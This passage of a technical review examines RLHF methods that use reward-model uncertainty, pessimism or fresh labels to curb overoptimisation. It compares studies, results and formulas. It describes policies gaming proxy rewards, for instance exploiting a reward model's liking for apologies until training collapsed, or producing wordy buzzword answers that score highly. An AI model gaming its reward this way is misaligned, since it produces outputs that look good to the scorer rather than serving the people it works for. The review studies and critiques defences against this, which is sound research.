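Coste and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a small coefficient (τ = 0.01) prevented the fall without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a τ of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that much of the possible improvement was lost.

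The evidence about the uncertainty itself is less direct than these results about quality. When the policy maximised the mean, the variance between ensemble members rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3 during training, so the ensemble became less certain as the policy moved away from the data. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, the variance rose by only 20%. This smaller rise doesn't show that the policy's answers were scored accurately, because a policy penalised for disagreement will move towards answers on which the members agree, including those they all overrate. Coste and colleagues did not compare the variance with the size of the proxy's error.

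### Does uncertainty rise with the error?

Yang and colleagues used the same gold model with a different source of uncertainty. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, trains one reward model with LoRA adapters and applies the Laplace approximation to the adapters' weights. The reward's variance depends on how much the score would change if those weights changed in directions the data leave uncertain.

Subtracting a multiple of this variance or of its square root gave higher gold scores in best-of-n selection than the unpenalised model, whose gold score fell when n was large. Combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble did better than the ensemble alone. The penalty grew with n, as it should, but the researchers did not test whether more uncertain answers were more overrated. They conclude that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, although their results section covers only best-of-n selection.

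Their formula for the combined method also understates the uncertainty. It treats the members' errors as independent, so five members that each have a standard deviation of 1 get a combined standard deviation of 0.45. But the members learned from the same comparisons, so they share any uncertainty caused by gaps in that data. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between members, so the result is 0.45 whether they all score an answer at 5 or their scores range from 0 to 10.

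Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, made the comparison that the other two studies lack. They trained a policy against a 7-billion-parameter proxy, saved its answers every 10 steps, and compared the proxy's uncertainty with the gap between the proxy's score and that of a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Their measure of uncertainty uses e, the list of numbers that the reward model computes just before its final layer:

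$$U = b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{training answers}} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

U is large for answers unlike those in the training data. It rose with the gap on both data sets, Reddit summaries and conversations. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap on summaries, and using five models did not help.

This is the best evidence here that a measure of uncertainty can signal overoptimisation, but it is weaker than it looks because the answers came from the whole training run. Both the uncertainty and the gap tend to grow during training, so even the number of training steps would show a similar relation to the gap. Penalising individual answers requires a measure that identifies the most overrated answers at a given step. Comparing answers from the same step would test whether the uncertainty does this.

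The formula for M also counts answers as evidence when comparing them provides none. Suppose every training answer is polite, which the model records as a feature with value 1. Since both answers in each pair are polite, 10,000 comparisons provide no information about how much politeness is worth. But M includes all 20,000 polite answers, which reduces the uncertainty about politeness to 0.007b. The Bayesian linear head in the last section avoids this because its formula uses the difference between the two answers.

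Zhang and colleagues use U in a method called AdvPO. Within the range that U allows, AdvPO chooses the weights for the reward model's final layer that make the policy look worst compared with a set of reference answers. It uses the same weights for all answers, which makes it less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. For example, if one answer has a feature value of 1 and another has −1, an error in that feature's weight cannot overrate both.

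They trained new reward models on human preferences and judged the policies' answers with GPT-4 and human annotators:

| Comparison | Summaries, wins and losses | Conversation, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 75% and 18% | 31% and 20% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 74% and 17% | 36.5% and 30.5% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 55% and 39% | 35.5% and 25% |
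| Penalty on each answer's U against ordinary PPO | 50% and 30% | 33.5% and 27% |
| Penalty on each answer's U against ensemble penalty | 64% and 26% | 39.5% and 31% |

Using uncertainty improved the answers on both data sets. On summaries, however, the reference answers seem to have mattered more, since AdvPO without them lost much more than PPO with them.

### Why a tuned penalty can help anyway

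An uncertainty penalty can improve a policy even when the variances are badly calibrated. Suppose there are 100 options whose true values have variance 1, and the error in their scores has variance 1 for half of them and 9 for the other half. On average, the highest-scoring option in the noisier half has a score of 7.1 and a true value of 0.7, while the highest-scoring option in the other half has a score of 3.2 and a true value of 1.6. Choosing by score therefore nearly always picks an option from the noisier half.

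Subtracting the error variance from each score changes the two averages to −1.9 and 2.2, so the learner now picks from the better group. If the variances are all too small by the same factor, subtracting a larger multiple of them can compensate, as before. But the penalised score of 2.2 is not a calibrated prediction of the option's value, which is 1.6.

Finding the right multiple requires information about true quality. Coste and colleagues used the gold score to choose theirs for best-of-n selection, although they found that many values worked. A developer without a gold model would need people to judge the optimised answers.

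If the uncertainty mainly measures distance from the training data, penalising it works like a stronger KL penalty. Some of the benefit may then come from keeping the policy close to the starting model rather than from information about errors. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing policies that have moved equally far from the starting model.

### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model stands in for people, but it also makes errors. Suppose an answer's gold score is its true value to people plus an error, the proxy's score adds a second error, and all three parts are independent with variance 1. Of 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score then has, on average, a proxy score of 4.3, a gold score of 2.9 and a true value of 1.4. A posterior perfectly calibrated against the gold model would predict 2.9, twice the true value.

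This happens because the proxy learns the gold model's mistakes as if they were preferences, and optimisation then favours them too. If the gold model rewards confident wrong answers, they count as an improvement in the test. The problem can be worse when the gold and proxy models were pretrained on much the same text, as Zhang and colleagues' were, since both were Llama models.

Simulated labels also avoid the problem of a wrong choice model. The gold model's labels all come from one consistent reward function, and the 25% of labels that Coste and colleagues reversed were chosen at random. People often make systematic mistakes, which averaging an ensemble's scores doesn't remove. Results with gold models therefore probably show the best case for how well uncertainty guards against overoptimisation.

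### Weighting the KL penalty by uncertainty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and multiply each answer's KL penalty by the variance of its reward. The policy can then move freely towards answers with reliable scores but is penalised more for moving towards others. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, against the average of ten reward models and measured quality with a larger reward model.

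They repeated the training 80 times with each method. The share of policies that did no better than the starting model fell from 29% with ordinary PPO to 5% with the new method. The average true reward did not differ significantly (0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the new method). If the rewards were roughly normally distributed across runs, both failure rates imply that the starting model scored about 0.16. Both methods therefore improved the model by similar amounts on average, but the new one did so more reliably.

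Knowing which answers were uncertain may not have caused this. In the published algorithm, ordinary PPO uses a KL coefficient of 1, while the new method uses the variance as its coefficient. If the average variance is above 1, the new method also has a stronger KL penalty overall. A third set of runs with a constant coefficient equal to the average variance would have separated the two explanations.

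Six more experiments used larger policies, but they provide no evidence about calibration. A language model gave each answer an interval for its score. The researchers drew the training reward at random from that interval and defined the true reward as its midpoint. By construction, the errors averaged zero and had exactly the stated variance.

Banerjee and colleagues also derive a formula for the best policy under their penalty, with a constant c:

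$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{c\,\sigma^2(y)}\right)$$

This formula is wrong unless all the variances are equal. Suppose c = 1 and two answers both have a reward of 1, with variances of 1 and 2. The formula makes the more certain answer 1.6 times as probable as the other. Adding 10 to both rewards, which changes no preference, raises this ratio to 245, and subtracting 2 from both makes the less certain answer more probable. In the derivation, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 should also have been divided by the variance. The experiments do not use the formula, so the mistake does not affect them.

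### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can also make a reward model cautious without estimating any uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

1. Draw 64 answers to a prompt and pick the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer.
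3. At the same time, keep the model's predictions close to the recorded comparisons.

If the comparisons show that an answer is good, lowering its score makes the predictions worse, so the score stays high. The score can fall freely when the comparisons contain little information about the answer.

Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model judged how often the policies' summaries were better than human-written ones. The starting model won 25.6% of the time.

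| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed. The policy trained on the pessimistic one did not, even though it moved about ten times as far from the starting model as the policies trained with the penalty. This is strong evidence that pessimism removed the errors that PPO would have exploited. But the best pessimistic result, 40.8%, was hardly better than the 40.2% from ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The gain was clearer on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the pessimistic method reached 98.3% and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty reached 91.8%. The scorer used to measure success on that task had also supplied the training labels.

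The method produces no interval or probability, so it has no calibration to test. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the chosen policy can be than any policy that the data cover well, but the limit contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. With rewards between −5 and 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is at least 75, which is uninformative because no two policies can differ by more than 10.

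### Giving uncertain answers less weight

Pan and colleagues use their conformal intervals in a method for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another common training algorithm. GRPO draws several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely.

One overrated answer can distort the whole group. In an example that Pan and colleagues give, a good, short answer scores 8 and a wordy answer full of buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so training makes the good answer less likely. Their remedy is to treat the width of each answer's interval as noise and multiply the answer's result by

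$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. This would reduce the influence of the wordy answer. But the method still subtracts the ordinary average of 9, so the good answer would still become less likely.

The noise formula also makes the variance four times too large. A 90% interval for a normal variable extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, but Pan and colleagues divide its full width by 1.645 instead of 3.29. If the group's variance is 5 and the true noise variance is 1, each answer should have a weight of 0.8, but the formula gives a noise variance of 4, which reduces the weight to 0.2.

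They trained no policy in their experiments, although they say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking. They tested the intervals on three fixed data sets. On the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals, their reward model was more accurate than competing methods were on the equivalent half of their own answers. This is useful evidence about ranking fixed answers, but they leave training, and the distribution shift it causes, to future work.

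### Measuring calibration during training

When a program can check answers, researchers can measure calibration on the policy's own outputs without a gold model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) did this for a judge model, using the judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained against this reward for 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers, which the researchers compared with an answer key that the judge never saw.

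The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. A simpler judge undervalued correct answers about twice as much, and its probabilities tracked accuracy about half as closely. The first judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often at every level of difficulty.

This shows that calibration can survive at least some optimisation. However, the policy was small, and its training was shorter than the 3,000 steps Coste and colleagues used. The judge also had to estimate whether answers were correct, not what people want. Nobody has published an equally direct measurement for preferences. That would require people to judge the policy's answers throughout training.

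### Do fresh labels restore calibration?

Fresh labels correct the errors on the options they cover, but the search then moves to other options that are still overrated. For example, the learner that assumes a prior variance of 4 predicts 2.8 for the highest-scoring of 100 options, which is really worth 1.8. After ten new measurements of that option, its prediction falls to 1.9. But it still predicts 2.4 for the option with the second-highest score, so it switches to that one, which is worth only 1.5. The developer has to repeat this until every option that looks attractive has fresh measurements.

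Experiments with repeated labelling are consistent with this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to label new answers in each round and then retrained the reward model. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the policy could improve. The study measured the gap between proxy and gold scores but did not measure the coverage of any uncertainty intervals.

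Because new labels are expensive, several methods adapt the reward model without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to produce. This made the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers and led to a better policy.

Weighting works best when the policy has not moved far, because after a large move few old comparisons resemble the new answers. Suppose rewards under the starting model are normal and training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/τ). If both answers in a comparison have to represent the current policy, n comparisons have an effective sample size of about n·e^(−4·KL). For 50,000 comparisons, that is about 900 at a KL divergence of 1 and 17 at a divergence of 2. Xu and colleagues' ordinary policy reached a divergence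 of 9.2 even with a KL penalty.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled answers during PPO, which also raised true reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model using the policy's internal states. In one of its examples, a reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. The policy's internal states differed between these answers and normal ones, so they could help detect exploitation.

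None of these three methods adds human judgements of the new answers. If no one has compared an answer containing the repeated phrase with one that doesn't, reweighting the old comparisons can't show that people dislike the phrase.

Fresh labels can also test calibration if the developer records the reward model's predictions before collecting the labels. Suppose the reward model compares pairs of the current policy's answers and, for a set of these pairs, assigns an 80% probability that people will prefer the answer it scores higher, but people do so only 70% of the time. About 140 labels would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would need new labels after each round of training, because labels used to retrain the reward model can no longer test it.
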